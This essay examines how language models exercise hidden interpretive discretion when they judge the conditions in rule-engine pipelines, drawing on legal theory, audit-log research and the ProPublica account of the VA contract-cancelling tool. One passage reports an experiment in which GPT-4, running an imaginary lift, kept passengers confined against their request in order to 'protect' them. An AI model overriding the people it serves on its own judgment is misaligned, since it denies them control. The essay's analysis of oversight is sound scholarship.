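# Discretionary judgment in the rule-based audit trails of AI pipelines

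## What a rule-based audit trail records and what it leaves out

In a hybrid pipeline, a learned model, today usually a large language model, reads a case, and a rule engine (software that applies explicit rules to given facts) derives the outcome. Developers have built such systems to check contracts against company policy, decide whether evidence counts as hearsay, and screen the output of other AI systems. They combine the two because a language model can interpret ordinary prose, such as a doctor's letter, but may answer the same question differently on different occasions. A rule engine cannot interpret such prose, but it always returns the same result for the same facts.

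Many of these pipelines also keep an audit trail, a stored record of the inputs, the rule, the outcome and the value of each condition. A condition is something the rule requires before its consequence follows, such as "the illness was sudden". Anyone who asks why a claim failed can look up which condition was recorded as false, information that a bare verdict from a model doesn't include. But "the illness was sudden" is itself a conclusion, and in a hybrid pipeline the model usually draws it. A condition judgment is a decision about whether a particular case meets a condition, and the reader is the person or model that makes it.

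### From case text to log entry

*PolicyGuard* (Malik, Singh and Azad, 2026) describes, stage by stage, a pipeline built at Fujitsu that checks non-disclosure agreements against a company's internal playbook. Software splits the contract, which is the case text, into clauses and retrieves those that look relevant to each rule. The retrieved clauses are the selected evidence. A language model then answers narrow true-or-false questions about that evidence, and its answers are the condition judgments.

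One rule in the system targets definitions of confidential information that are too broad, and it needs five answers. Does the definition include written information (W)? Does the agreement require a confidentiality mark on it (M)? Does the definition include oral information (O), and must someone confirm that information in writing (S)? Does the agreement waive marking altogether (X)? A solver called Z3 combines the answers by a fixed formula:

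(W and not M) or (O and not S) or X

If the formula is true, the system logs an overbroad definition as a high-severity issue, along with the rule and the supporting text.

In some pipelines, the model also chooses which rule governs the case before the derivation begins. PolicyGuard avoids this choice at review time by running every rule against the contract. Its rules were already shaped by interpretation when the engine was built. A refinement step widened the playbook's wording and added the last alternative, X, which was not in the original text, and a language model then translated the result into logic. Legal experts can inspect and edit all of these pieces, which is a large part of the system's appeal.

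*Explainable Rule Application via Structured Prompting* (Sadowski and Chudziak, 2025) uses a similar division for hearsay, which American evidence law defines roughly as a statement made outside court and offered to prove that what it asserts is true. In the paper's worked example, Martin smiled and nodded when an officer asked whether he had punched James. The model has to classify the nod as a statement before the solver has anything to work on. Sadowski and Chudziak note that the solver's guarantee covers the application of the rule, given whatever the model extracted.

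### A travel claim and its log

For example, a hypothetical travel insurer pays medical costs if the policy covered the trip (A), the illness was sudden (B), and either the traveller gave prompt notice (C) or the delay was excusable (D). In logical form, the rule is A and B and (C or D).

A traveller needs emergency gallbladder surgery on the fourth day of a holiday. The clinic's letter mentions ten days of mild discomfort, followed by severe pain on the night of 3 May. The traveller writes to the insurer 23 days after the operation and explains that two of those weeks went by in hospital. The pipeline pays, and stores this:

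| Log entry | Content | Supplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Claim form, clinic letter, booking confirmation | Claimant |
| Evidence selected for B | "Severe pain began on the night of 3 May" | Model |
| Rule selected | Medical expenses abroad, version 3 | Model |
| A, policy covered the trip | True | Model |
| B, illness was sudden | True | Model |
| C, notice was prompt | False | Model |
| D, delay was excusable | True | Model |
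| Derivation | A and B and (C or D) = true | Rule engine |
| Outcome | Pay | Rule engine |
| Seal | Hash of this entry and the one before it | Logging software |

Six of the ten entries come from the model, and they differ a good deal in how much judgment they required. Condition A is close to a comparison of dates, while B and D depend on words the policy does not define. The evidence entry for B omits the ten days of discomfort, the only fact in the file that counts against "sudden". A reviewer would have to open the clinic letter to find it. If the model had answered false for B, the engine would have applied the rules just as rigorously and refused the claim, and the log would have been just as complete.

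### What an outsider can prove from the log

Under this rule, these condition values lead to payment. An outsider can confirm that much by running the rule again, without trusting the insurer's software. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (2026), a proposal for controlling autonomous AI systems, relies on this property. Because the evaluation is deterministic, a third party can repeat it on the recorded inputs and compare the results.

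Replaying a decision requires the attribute values, however, and some systems do not keep them. AgenticRei, the policy engine in *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (2026), logs the matched rule, a fingerprint of the policy version, and the names of the attributes involved, but not their values. An investigator can learn which rules were in force but may be unable to reproduce the decision. For the travel claim, an equivalent log would show that the decision depended on whether the illness was sudden, but not whether it was.

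The seal protects the record against later changes. Nakrani (2026), in *AuditWeave*, describes the usual method, a hash chain. A hash is a short fingerprint of data that changes if the data change. Each entry's hash covers its content, its position and the previous entry's hash, so after any alteration the stored hashes no longer match the entries. Nakrani edited, reordered, deleted and inserted entries in 2,000 trials, and verification detected the tampering every time. Someone who controls the storage can still hide a change by recomputing the whole chain, unless an outside party holds a copy of the latest hash. The method also assumes that the entries were recorded honestly. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026), which anchors such hashes in a blockchain, likewise states that the anchor is evidence that a record exists and is intact, but not that its content is true or correct.

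An unaltered log may also be incomplete. Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, point out that a log cannot show an event that nobody recorded, so testing completeness requires a second record from another source, such as a mail gateway's list of deliveries. They examine six claims that operators commonly make about their AI agents and list what even good records cannot verify for each. For the claim that an agent follows a stated policy, they list semantic rules, such as a rule that a message disclose no identifying information. Whether an illness was sudden is the same kind of question. A complete and unaltered field can hold the answer, but checking that answer means reading the medical file.

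Builders of hybrid pipelines tend to promise more than replay. *PolicyLLM* (2026), a representative case, compiles an organisation's written policy into decision graphs, validates them with Z3, applies them to a language model's outputs, and writes every decision to a hash-chained log for regulators to inspect. *PolicyLLM* fairly objects that the dominant methods leave no record for each output of which rules applied or whether the output met them. Compliance teams write the rules, and the system extracts, validates, enforces and logs them. The extraction step matters because turning prose into a decision graph means settling what the prose requires.

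On a policy-compliance benchmark, the system reached a recall of 0.72 and a precision of 0.77, the best of ten methods. It missed 28% of what it should have found, and 23% of what it reported was wrong. A hash chain would preserve the wrong results as securely as the correct ones. On a separate test, the system produced no ungrounded claims, but its designers do not guarantee the same in deployment.

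Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya (2026), in *Policy-as-Skill*, measured the completeness of audit records separately from the accuracy of decisions. They ran 600 policy tasks through several variants of a system that logs evidence, policy versions and review decisions. One variant left the decision to the model. It scored 1.000 for audit completeness, meaning that every field needed to reconstruct the decision was present, and 53.8% for accuracy. Another variant added a deterministic controller that could override the model. It also scored 1.000 for completeness, with 61.2% accuracy, but gave a different decision on 401 of the 600 tasks. The controller corrected 181 wrong decisions, made 137 right ones wrong and replaced one wrong decision with another in the remaining 83. The model was small and the policies were synthetic, so the accuracy figures are a poor guide to what a current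 frontier model would achieve. But completeness and accuracy are separate measures whatever the model's size, and *Policy-as-Skill* treats completeness only as a measure of whether a decision can be reconstructed.

### Traceability and accountability

The travel log provides traceability, which means that someone can follow an outcome back to the recorded rule and condition values that produced it. Other definitions are broader. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, include the design choices, data and responsible parties behind a system's behaviour, and *Outlining Traceability* (2021) adds the purpose for which people built the system. Under these definitions, the insurer would also have to record who wrote the model's question about suddenness and who approved it.

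Even in the wide sense, traceability only connects things. *From Traceability to Justifiability* (Azarang, 2026) distinguishes it from justifiability, which is whether the evidence available at the time justified the step. Only a test of justifiability can show that a step was unjustified. The paper is about releasing AI systems into use, and it proposes a formal check that the required links between evaluation, approval and deployed system exist. The check does not cover whether an approver gave the decision any real thought. A check of that type on the travel claim could confirm that B had evidence attached, but not that the evidence was good enough.

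In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the public-administration scholar Mark Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between people or institutions in which an actor must explain and defend their actions to a forum, such as a court, a parliament, an audit office or a superior. The forum can question the actor and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens treats the possibility of consequences as essential, because without it the actor is only providing information. Transparency also falls short of accountability, because publishing a record does not oblige any particular body to examine it.

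Suppose the insurer had refused the claim because the model returned false for B, and the traveller complained to an ombudsman. The insurer is the actor here, because Bovens has in mind individuals and organisations, which can owe an explanation and bear a penalty, and the model can do neither. Giving an account usually begins with information, and the log is a good source of that. The ombudsman then asks why ten days of mild discomfort should stop an attack of severe pain from being sudden. On this point, the log contains only the word "false" and a line from the clinic letter. It shows how the refusal followed from that answer, but to justify the answer itself, somebody at the insurer has to go back to the file and defend a reading of the policy, perhaps for the first time.

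Ojewale and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in their own audit trails, which establish the order of events but don't show that one caused another. People must still assign responsibility through "contextual interpretation and organizational judgment". The insurer can't solve this problem just by writing "human oversight" into its procedures. In *LAAF*, Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) reviewed 122 studies of accountability for language-model applications and found that the literature often invokes oversight without stating who does the review, what evidence they use, and what authority they have to overrule.

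### Error, noise and discretion

The ombudsman's question could expose one of three situations. The answer for B may be an error, because the policy and the file together require the opposite answer. It may be noise, meaning that the same model would answer differently if given the same file again. Or the insurer may have had discretion to choose between answers that the rule and the evidence both permit. The log entry looks the same in all three cases, but the remedies differ. An error requires correction, noise requires a more consistent way of reading the file, and discretion requires someone with the authority to choose and a reason for the choice.

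PolicyGuard's results distinguish consistency from accuracy. Malik and colleagues tested the system on 475 decisions (95 guidelines applied to five contracts) and compared the results with those of the company's own legal team. Accuracy was 93.4%, so roughly 31 decisions were wrong. Calling every contract compliant would have scored 86.5%. They then ran everything ten times. The system gave the same decision in all ten runs for 97.0% of the items, and the right decision in all ten for 92.1%. Because each decision has only two possible values, the difference of 4.9 points, about 23 decisions, must be items the system got wrong in every run, which rerunning the pipeline would not have flagged.

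In one of their case studies, a contract met a rule's formal condition, but the legal reviewers used their discretion and decided, after looking at the wider contract, that the flagged clause needed no action. They treated the finding as an exception and left the rule unchanged, because narrowing it might have made it work less well on future contracts. Nobody had made a mistake, and the reviewers only had to choose what to do once the condition was met. In the travel claim, discretion is needed to decide whether the condition is met at all. "Sudden" has clear cases and also cases that its meaning does not settle, which legal theorists call open texture, so two conscientious claims handlers could read the same clinic letter and disagree about whether the word applies.

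Variation between runs can hint at discretion. The few PolicyGuard decisions that varied clustered around ambiguous pairings of policy and clause. But consistency doesn't rule discretion out. A model that always answers "sudden" in cases like the gallbladder claim has still picked one of two permitted answers.

Accuracy scores blur the distinction further because a benchmark normally stores one correct label for each item and counts any other answer as an error, even a defensible one. A single expert supplied the labels in *Policy-as-Skill*, and Mohsenzadegan and colleagues do not present them as an independently adjudicated standard. Some of the 46.2% of decisions that did not match the label may have been reasonable readings of the policy, but there is no way to tell how many without a second expert.

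## Discretion in applying a rule: what legal scholarship established

Legal scholars have argued for most of a century about how much freedom judges and officials have in deciding whether a general word covers a particular case. Much of that argument also applies to a model that answers "true" or "false" for each condition.

### Clear cases, doubtful cases and purpose

In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (1958), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart imagined a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly covers a car, but it is less clear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates, toy cars or aeroplanes. Hart argued that a general word must have a core of standard cases, or people could not communicate with it. He described a penumbra around this core, made up of cases that share some features with the standard ones and lack others.

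Hart called this the open texture of general words in *The Concept of Law* (1961), borrowing the term from the philosopher Friedrich Waismann. Frederick Schauer points out in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (2008) that Waismann meant something narrower, that even a precise word can become uncertain when something unforeseen happens. The travel policy could raise both problems. Whether notice after 23 days is "prompt" was debatable from the start. Checking that "the policy covered the trip" normally means comparing dates, but the answer becomes uncertain if a cancelled flight keeps a traveller abroad past the last insured day.

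Hart's conclusion about logic applies directly to rule engines. Logic determines what follows once someone has classified the toy car as a vehicle, but it "is silent on how to classify particulars". In the penumbra, someone has to take responsibility for the classification, and can have good reasons for it that are not logically conclusive. A model that returns "condition met" for a core case is applying the rule. If it returns the same answer for a penumbral case, it has settled a question that the rule left open, yet the engine treats the two answers identically. Adding a third value, "doubtful", would help only partly, because the line between core and penumbra is itself fuzzy, as Schauer notes, and the model would need judgment to decide when to use it.

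Designers still make a choice when they define the word. Hart considered a judge who picks three features of ordinary vehicles (they run on land, carry a person and propel themselves) and treats them as the test in every context. An electric toy car would then be a vehicle and a bicycle would not, whatever the rule's purpose. Hart objected that the judge chooses this test without considering the consequences. An insurer that defines "sudden" as "first symptoms less than 48 hours before treatment" would get very consistent answers, but it would refuse the gallbladder claim because of ten days of mild discomfort.

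The American legal theorist Lon Fuller (1958), in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, denied that words alone settle even the easy cases. He asked whether Hart's rule against vehicles in the park would exclude a working army truck that local patriots wanted to mount on a pedestal there as a war memorial. Fuller argued that we exclude a noisy car without hesitation only because any purpose we can imagine for the rule, such as quiet or safety, would exclude it.

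Fuller's other example was a five-dollar fine for sleeping in a railway station. One man, waiting at 3 a.m. for a delayed train, sits upright and snores gently. Another has brought a blanket and pillow and settled down for the night, but the police arrest him before he falls asleep. He asked whether a judge who fined the second man and freed the first would be unfaithful to the law, and clearly expected the answer to be no.

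In a hybrid pipeline, the condition would be "the person slept in the station". A literal reader returns true for the passenger and false for the man with the blanket, so the engine fines the passenger. A reader that follows the rule's purpose returns the opposite values. That result may well be fairer, but the log then records an exception to the rule as a factual finding that the snoring passenger was not asleep. The PolicyGuard reviewers handled their exception more openly, by leaving the condition marked as met.

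Purpose also matters in the travel claim. According to the dates in the file, the discomfort began before the traveller left home. That counts against the claim if the word "sudden" is meant to exclude illnesses that travellers already know about, but it hardly matters if the word is meant to exclude treatment planned before the trip. The log doesn't show which purpose, if any, the model assumed.

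Schauer thinks Fuller's example is good but his explanation of it is poor. The truck is a problem only because it is plainly a vehicle, and nobody would worry that the rule might prohibit a bed of poppies. Words therefore carry some meaning before anyone asks about purpose. Hart conceded in 1983 that a legal system could use purpose or intention to mark out the core. Schauer sees part of the remaining dispute as one about roles, namely whether a particular decision-maker should have the power to depart from the words when they produce a bad result. Builders of AI systems face this question too. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) lists the choice between textual and purposive interpretation among the design decisions for systems that must comply with law. If the builders of a pipeline never make that choice, the model will still interpret each condition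 one way or another.

### Judgment, finality and freedom from standards

Hart believed that judges in the penumbra exercise discretion and, in effect, make law. The American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin replied in "The Model of Rules" (1967) that the word "discretion" has several senses. A sergeant ordered to take the five most experienced men on patrol must use judgment, because the order does not define experience. But the order sets a standard, and the sergeant can get it wrong. Dworkin called this weak discretion. He used the same label for officials whose decisions nobody has the authority to reverse, such as an umpire. A sergeant told to pick any five men has strong discretion, because his orders set no standard for the choice, although others can still criticise the choice as foolish or unfair.

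Most condition judgments resemble the choice of the five most experienced men. The insurer asks the model whether the illness was sudden, not which travellers deserve money. The organisation around the model determines whether its answer is also final. If nobody ever reopens a condition value, the model has the umpire's kind of discretion in practice, even though nobody decided to grant it.

The insurer has not granted strong discretion either, but a vague enough condition comes close to granting it. Schauer mentions legal phrases that may have no clear cases on their own, such as the "best interests" of a child, or a speed limit that only requires driving to be "reasonable" and "prudent". "The delay was excusable" is much the same unless the policy adds criteria.

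Dworkin's main disagreement with Hart was over hard cases, and his best-known example is *Riggs v. Palmer* (New York, 1889). Elmer Palmer had killed his grandfather and stood to inherit under the will. Read literally, the statute gave him the property, but the court refused. Dworkin argued that the judges were not free to choose, because they were bound by the principle that nobody should profit from their own wrong. He thought that even a hard case usually has a better answer, and that a judge who misses it has made a mistake. Hart would say that the law did not settle the case and the judges had to choose.

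A follower of Dworkin could call a contested answer about the gallbladder claim an error even if nobody can prove it, whereas a follower of Hart could accept both answers as permitted. Under both views, reaching an answer takes more than deduction. Under Dworkin's, the reader also needs access to the principles behind the policy, which a pipeline does not supply when it passes the model only one clause and one sentence from a clinic letter.

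### Finding the facts

Disputes about what counts as a "vehicle" under a rule banning vehicles from a park usually assume that everyone knows what was in the park. Jerome Frank, an American appeals judge, thought that lawyers paid too little attention to how courts establish such facts. His *Say It with Music* (1948) expresses the conventional theory of judging as R × F = D, in which a rule applied to the facts gives the decision. Frank objected that F looks objective but isn't, because the judge did not see the events. Witnesses may have misperceived them, misremember them or lie, and the judge may misjudge the witnesses. He therefore rewrote the formula as R × SF = D, with S for "subjective".

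In Frank's example, Mr Angry sues Mr Brash for assault. One witness swears that he saw Brash hit Angry in the eye on a certain Thursday, and two others swear that they were with Brash all day and that it did not happen. The trial judge may believe the single witness, and no higher court can call that an error. Frank also recalled a judge who told him how he had decided a case in favour of Frank's client. The judge thought that the other side was right on the law but that the result would be unjust, so he "decided to lick him on the facts", knowing that the appeal court would not disturb his findings.

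A hybrid pipeline comes very close to computing Frank's original formula, with the condition values as F. Each of those values can combine two judgments. If the log shows "false" for B, the model may have rejected the letter's account of when the severe pain began, or accepted the account but not counted the illness as sudden. Frank's argument concerns the first kind of judgment and Hart's the second, and a single truth value doesn't distinguish them. Frank's story also shows how a decision-maker can reach a preferred outcome through the findings of fact without changing the rule.

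One obstacle Frank described is smaller in these systems. Appeal courts defer to trial judges partly because a written transcript doesn't record gestures, facial expressions or tone of voice. The insurer's model worked from a letter, and an ombudsman can read the same letter. Anyone with the time and authority to go back to the file can therefore review the model's finding on the same evidence.

### How rules constrain despite vagueness

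Rules can constrain the officials who apply them. Schauer (1991), in *Rules and the Rule of Law*, describes a rule as an entrenched generalisation. A minimum driving age of sixteen excludes some responsible fifteen-year-olds and admits some reckless older drivers. The minimum age works as a rule to the extent that officials follow it in those cases too, instead of asking each time who would drive responsibly. Schauer contrasts this with particularistic decision-making, in which officials treat a generalisation as only a rule of thumb and aim for the best result in each case. Real systems fall on a continuum between the two.

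His example is a police officer who may ticket only drivers exceeding 55 miles per hour. The officer determines how fast a car was going but cannot decide which speeds are unlawful or excuse someone who was speeding. If her instructions were simply to "ensure safe driving", she would decide far more.

By the same reasoning, the travel rule constrains the insurer's model, which has no field for recording that the traveller was careless or that the claim seemed expensive. This is much more restrictive than letting a model simply decide whether to pay, and it is a good argument for building hybrid pipelines. But the rule engine entrenches only the formula. If the model answers "sudden" according to whether payment seems right overall, the rule becomes a rule of thumb again, and the derivation will look no different. The strength of the constraint also varies by condition. Comparing dates leaves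 the model about as little room for judgment as a speed gun leaves the officer, while deciding what is "excusable" leaves much more.

Schauer's later article defends accepting some bad results from a rule, because preventing them can require letting judges, bureaucrats and police officers rewrite the rule whenever they believe, perhaps wrongly, that they can improve on it. The argument seems at least as strong for a model whose interpretation of a policy's purpose nobody has examined.

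### Conditions and consequences in German law

German administrative law has separate names for two powers that English-speaking lawyers often both call "discretion". German lawyers divide a legal rule into its conditions (*Tatbestand*) and its consequence (*Rechtsfolge*). Eifert (2008), in *Letztentscheidungsbefugnisse der Verwaltung*, explains that *Ermessen* is a choice on the consequence side, which statutes usually signal with the word *kann* ("may"). Under the Assembly Act, for example, the authorities may ban a demonstration or impose requirements on it if it directly endangers public safety. Once the danger exists, they choose whether to act and which measure to take.

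*Beurteilungsspielraum*, roughly "room for assessment", applies to a rule's condition rather than its consequence. In Eifert's example, a permit can depend on whether noise is *erheblich* ("significant"), a condition that leaves wide room for evaluation.

The distinction between *Ermessen* (discretion over the consequence) and *Beurteilungsspielraum* (latitude in judging whether a condition is met) shows where judgment remains in a hybrid pipeline. Once the travel rule's formula comes out true, the engine always returns "pay". A developer who says that a deterministic engine has removed discretion is right about *Ermessen* but not about *Beurteilungsspielraum*, because the model still has to judge whether the illness was sudden. When the PolicyGuard reviewers left a flagged clause alone, they exercised discretion over the consequence, after the engine had finished.

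German law also distinguishes room to interpret a term from authority to make the final decision about it. Mohr Siebeck's *Unbestimmte Rechtsbegriffe und Beurteilungsspielraum* (2025), a textbook supplement, starts from the fact that legislatures cannot regulate every possible dispute specifically, so they write the conditions of rules in broad terms that officials must interpret. But Eifert points out that almost every legal term unavoidably leaves some room for evaluation, so that room alone does not show that the legislature wanted officials to have the final say. Unless the law gives them that authority, a court decides for itself whether, for example, noise was significant.

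The Bundesverwaltungsgericht's *Scope and limits of the margin of appreciation exercised by administrative judges* (2025), a conference speech from Germany's highest administrative court, lists the recognised exceptions, which include the marking of examinations, certain decisions by independent expert bodies, and some forecasts that depend on wider political or economic conditions. Where science has no accepted method for answering a technical question, the courts check only whether the authority's assumptions are tenable. Under *Ermessen*, by contrast, a court must always respect the authority's choice and look only for errors in how the authority made it. The authority can still lose that freedom. For example, it would have to ban a demonstration that directly threatened the lives of everyone taking part if no lesser measure would remove the danger.

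The distinction has many critics. Eifert argues that both kinds of freedom limit judicial protection in the same way, so it makes little sense to treat only one as a constitutional problem. Hwang (2016), in *Diskussionsbericht zum Vortrag von Matthias Jestaedt*, reports that German administrative law still largely accepts the distinction. Section 35a of the Administrative Procedure Act relies on it to limit full automation.

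German courts require a specific reason before they defer to an authority's interpretation of a condition, and the difficulty of interpreting the condition is not enough. A pipeline without routine review reverses this default. The model's interpretation of "sudden" stands unless somebody objects, and nobody has had to justify deferring to it.

### Confining, structuring and checking

In *Discretionary Justice* (1969), the American administrative lawyer Kenneth Culp Davis argued that officials need some discretion to fit decisions to individual circumstances, but that it should be confined, structured and checked. *Confining* discretion means setting its outer limits and removing what officials do not need. *Structuring* it means getting officials to use what remains in an orderly way, with published policies, findings, reasons and precedents. *Checking* it means having someone else, such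 as a superior or a court, review the decisions.

Rule engines are very good at confining discretion on the consequence side, but confining it on the condition side has a drawback. If the insurer replaced "prompt notice" with "notice within 14 days", C would leave nothing to interpret. The gallbladder claimant, who wrote after 23 days, would fail that condition, and the notice question would then depend on whether the delay was "excusable", so the judgment would move from C to D. If the insurer also deleted D, it would refuse a person who spent two of those weeks in hospital.

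Structuring discretion would mean publishing what the insurer understands by "sudden" and keeping earlier decisions as precedents that the reader must follow or distinguish. Interpretive instructions in a prompt do this in a modest way. He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) found in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* that such instructions made models' judgments more consistent. Checking discretion requires a person with the authority to overrule a condition value.

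### From street-level officials to system designers

Davis was thinking of officials. The political scientist Michael Lipsky showed in *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980) how much of government consists of their individual decisions. Teachers, police officers and welfare workers face more demand than they have time for, in situations too varied for a rulebook to cover. The routines they develop to cope become, in effect, the policy that the public experiences. For example, a statute might refer to an "excusable delay", but the official handling the case decides which delays qualify.

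Two decades later, Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis argued in "From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies" (2002) that computers were taking this power away. They drew on the Dutch systems for student grants and traffic fines. At first, officials handled the files themselves. Later, software guided them through each case on a screen. In the final stage, the system made the routine decisions, and hardly any official looked at an individual file. Bovens and Zouridis concluded that discretion had passed to the people who design such systems and turn legislation into software. They were concerned that the traditional controls on officials did not reach these designers. Their argument was limited to agencies that process large numbers of standardised decisions.

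Designers can exercise this power by accident. Danielle Citron's "Technological Due Process" (2008) describes a Colorado benefits system into which programmers put more than 900 incorrect rules between 2004 and 2007. For example, the software denied food stamps to people with past drug convictions, which Colorado law did not allow. The programmers introduced these changes while translating legal text into code, and officials then applied them as if they were the law, although nobody had voted for them or consulted the public.

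In a hybrid pipeline, designers still do much of what Bovens and Zouridis described. They choose the rules, the wording of the questions, the documents that the model receives and the model itself. Models now do some of the translation too, as in PolicyGuard. For a condition such as "the policy covered the trip", the designers arguably hold any discretion there is, because they decided in advance how the dates would be compared, much as the designers of a speed-camera system decide how a measurement becomes a fine.

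That description does not fit "the illness was sudden". The designers wrote the question, but they did not decide the gallbladder claim and may never have thought about an illness with a mild start. He and colleagues show the gap in a small experiment. They had GPT-4, now an old model, operate an imaginary lift under Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, the first of which forbids harming a human or allowing one to come to harm through inaction. Passengers told the model that the city was in lockdown because of a deadly virus. When a couple then got in and asked for the lobby, the model kept the doors shut to protect them. After learning that some time had passed, it let them out, reasoning that further confinement might do more harm than good. The laws had not changed, and neither Asimov nor the experimenters had specified when protection becomes harm. A current model might well open the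 doors at once, but it would still have to interpret "harm".

Designers can reasonably reply that they can test a model before they deploy it, and that if it reads a condition the same way every time, choosing the model amounts to adopting its reading. PolicyGuard's steady results over repeated runs suggest that such stability is achievable. This argument is a good reason to hold the organisation responsible for the results, but it is less convincing as an account of who decided. An insurer that tests a model on a thousand old claims will learn how often it agrees with the staff, but not how it will treat an illness unlike any in those claims. A supplier's update can also change the model's reading without anyone at the insurer editing a rule.

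These pipelines bring back the case-by-case interpretation of vague words that the Dutch systems had removed. The resemblance to Lipsky's officials is limited, because two caseworkers might read "sudden" differently, whereas a single model can apply the same questionable reading to every claimant.

Such a model also makes the kind of change Citron described harder to find. In Colorado, a lawyer could identify the wrong rules by comparing the software with the regulations. In the travel pipeline, the coded condition and the policy can match word for word, since both require a sudden illness. If the model consistently takes "sudden" to mean "without any earlier symptom", the insurer has narrowed its cover, but comparing the code with the policy will not reveal the change.

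## How a model decides whether a condition is met

If the insurer's model applies "sudden" too narrowly, the cause may be the model itself or a choice the insurer's engineers made before it ran. They chose which text the model would receive, how to word the question, what guidance to attach and which answers to allow. Any of these choices can change the value of B even when the rule and the engine stay the same.

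### The text the model receives

An unusually well-documented example comes from the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals and clinics for veterans. In March 2025, Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer, wrote a tool that used a language model to find contracts the department could cancel. He worked for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting body that Elon Musk then ran. An executive order had given agencies 30 days to review their contracts, and the VA had about 76,000 of them. Lavingia finished the first version on his second day on the job. ProPublica, which obtained the code, reported in June 2025 that the tool had flagged more than 2,000 contracts as "munchable", Lavingia's word for contracts to cancel.

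The tool's rules were part of the prompt and the model applied them itself, so it was not quite a hybrid pipeline. The model still had to judge whether conditions were met, such as whether a contract supported direct patient care. It read only the first 10,000 characters of each contract, or about 2,500 words, before judging. Lavingia said he had to use an older model that the VA already had a contract for.

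The cut-off affected some conditions more than others. A contract's first few pages may well show what the supplier sells, but procurement experts told ProPublica that those pages were very unlikely to mention diversity programmes. The prompt also asked the model to flag contracts related to such programmes, and the model flagged very few for that reason. A negative answer could therefore mean either that a contract had nothing to do with diversity or that the model never received the relevant page.

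The tool also got facts wrong that needed no interpretation. Models are generally good at extracting plainly stated facts, even from clinical notes, but this one put the value of around 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, when some were worth as little as $35,000. In some cases it had picked an irrelevant number from the page, and in others the code had given it an outdated version of the contract. A model was unnecessary for this task because public databases already held the correct figures.

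Other pipelines search the document for relevant passages instead of cutting it off. *From Large Language Model Predicates to Logic Tensor Networks* (Haufe and Stolzenburg, 2026) describes one that was tested on purchasing documents from a German public university. It uses eight conditions to decide whether a supplier's document is a valid offer or something else, such as an invoice. They include whether the document has an offer number, a period of validity and a title that identifies it as an offer. For each condition, the software ranks overlapping passages by their wording and meaning and gives the model the top six. The documents average about two pages, so six passages probably cover most of the text.

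In a long file, the model's decision depends much more on what its search finds. A search for evidence that an illness was sudden is likely to find "severe pain began on the night of 3 May" before "ten days of mild discomfort", because the first phrase is closer to the wording of the condition. The model could then reasonably conclude from the first passage that the illness was sudden, and so be wrong about the claim.

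### The question and the guidance

Orlando Advocate's *DOGE Developed Error-Prone AI Tool to “Munch” Veterans Affairs Contracts*, a reprint of ProPublica's analysis, quotes the VA prompt, which sorted contracts into levels. Direct patient care was level 0 and "necessary consultants that can't be insourced" were level 1, and the department was to keep both. The model was to flag anything "multiple layers removed from veterans care" and any services that the department's own employees could easily take over. The prompt did not explain how to count layers or what made a consultant necessary.

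ProPublica found that the two instructions about layers and in-house staff affected the results most. The model flagged several contracts for internet service. Its stated reasons were that connectivity was several layers removed from clinical care and that the department could probably provide it in-house. But the prompt also said to keep healthcare IT infrastructure that directly supported patient care, which could have justified the opposite answer.

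Long lists of examples did not remove the problem. The prompt listed seventeen kinds of audit, inspection and compliance review that the model should not flag. The model still flagged many such contracts as "soft services", a category that had its own long list of examples. In one case, the model's response described the services as essential to accurate medical records and billing, then flagged the contract on the grounds that they were administrative support.

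Lavingia and his colleagues also revised the prompt after looking at early results. Under the heading "important clarifications based on past analysis errors", they instructed the model to flag three further kinds of contract. ProPublica noted that every clarification addressed cases where the model had flagged too little. Lavingia guessed that a colleague had thought an earlier version was not aggressive enough. Such revisions can change how a model interprets every later contract, but someone who sees only the word "munchable" in the output cannot tell they were made.

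Lawyers who use a method called Rulemapping prepare the guidance much more carefully. They draw a legal rule as a tree, with the final question at the root and the individual conditions at the leaves (von Cossel, 2026, *Beyond Imperfect Alternatives with Rulemapping*). German courts, law firms and agencies have used the method without AI for more than two decades. In the newer variant, a language model decides the conditions that need interpretation, and ordinary software computes the rest, such as whether a limitation period has expired.

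For each leaf that the model answers, an expert writes a short summary of the relevant law from commentaries, landmark decisions and administrative guidance, with a few examples. When a court changes the meaning of one term, the expert can edit that leaf without changing the others. For the statute in von Cossel's study, a legal researcher who did not specialise in it took about three hours to build the tree and write the guidance, and another four to five hours to refine them on about 50 posts outside the main test. That is little work for a rule that a system may apply thousands of times. Writing such guidance is close to what Davis meant by structuring discretion, but the guidance is still an interpretation, because the expert chooses which decisions to summarise and how.

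### A tree for incitement to hatred

The statute is section 130(1) of the German Criminal Code. Its first variant punishes anyone who incites hatred against certain groups, or calls for violent or arbitrary measures against them, in a manner suited to disturbing the public peace. The penalty is three months to five years in prison. As a formula, the tree is:

(H or V) and P and (G or S or I)

H means that the statement incites hatred, V that it calls for violent or arbitrary measures, and P that it is suited to disturbing the public peace. The last three conditions describe the target, which can be a national, racial, religious or ethnic group (G), a section of the population (S), or an individual whom the speaker attacks for belonging to one of these (I). The model must answer yes or no at each leaf, and the software combines the answers from the leaves up to the root.

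Von Cossel applies the tree to a social media post that describes "German potatoes" as a degenerate race and calls for wiping them out and replacing them. *Kartoffel* (potato) is a derogatory slang word for ethnic Germans. V is true because the post calls for violence, and G is true because Germans are a national group. S is also true because Germans make up only about 90% of the country's residents and are therefore a section of the population.

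The remaining condition is P. Von Cossel, relying on a legal commentary, argues that P is false because a demographic majority cannot face the vulnerability and realistic threat of exclusion that it requires. The formula is then "true and false and true", which evaluates to false, so the post is not a crime under this provision. P is pivotal, meaning that the opposite value would reverse the outcome. A reader who thought that a call to exterminate any group could disturb the public peace would judge P true, and the same tree would then classify the post as criminal.

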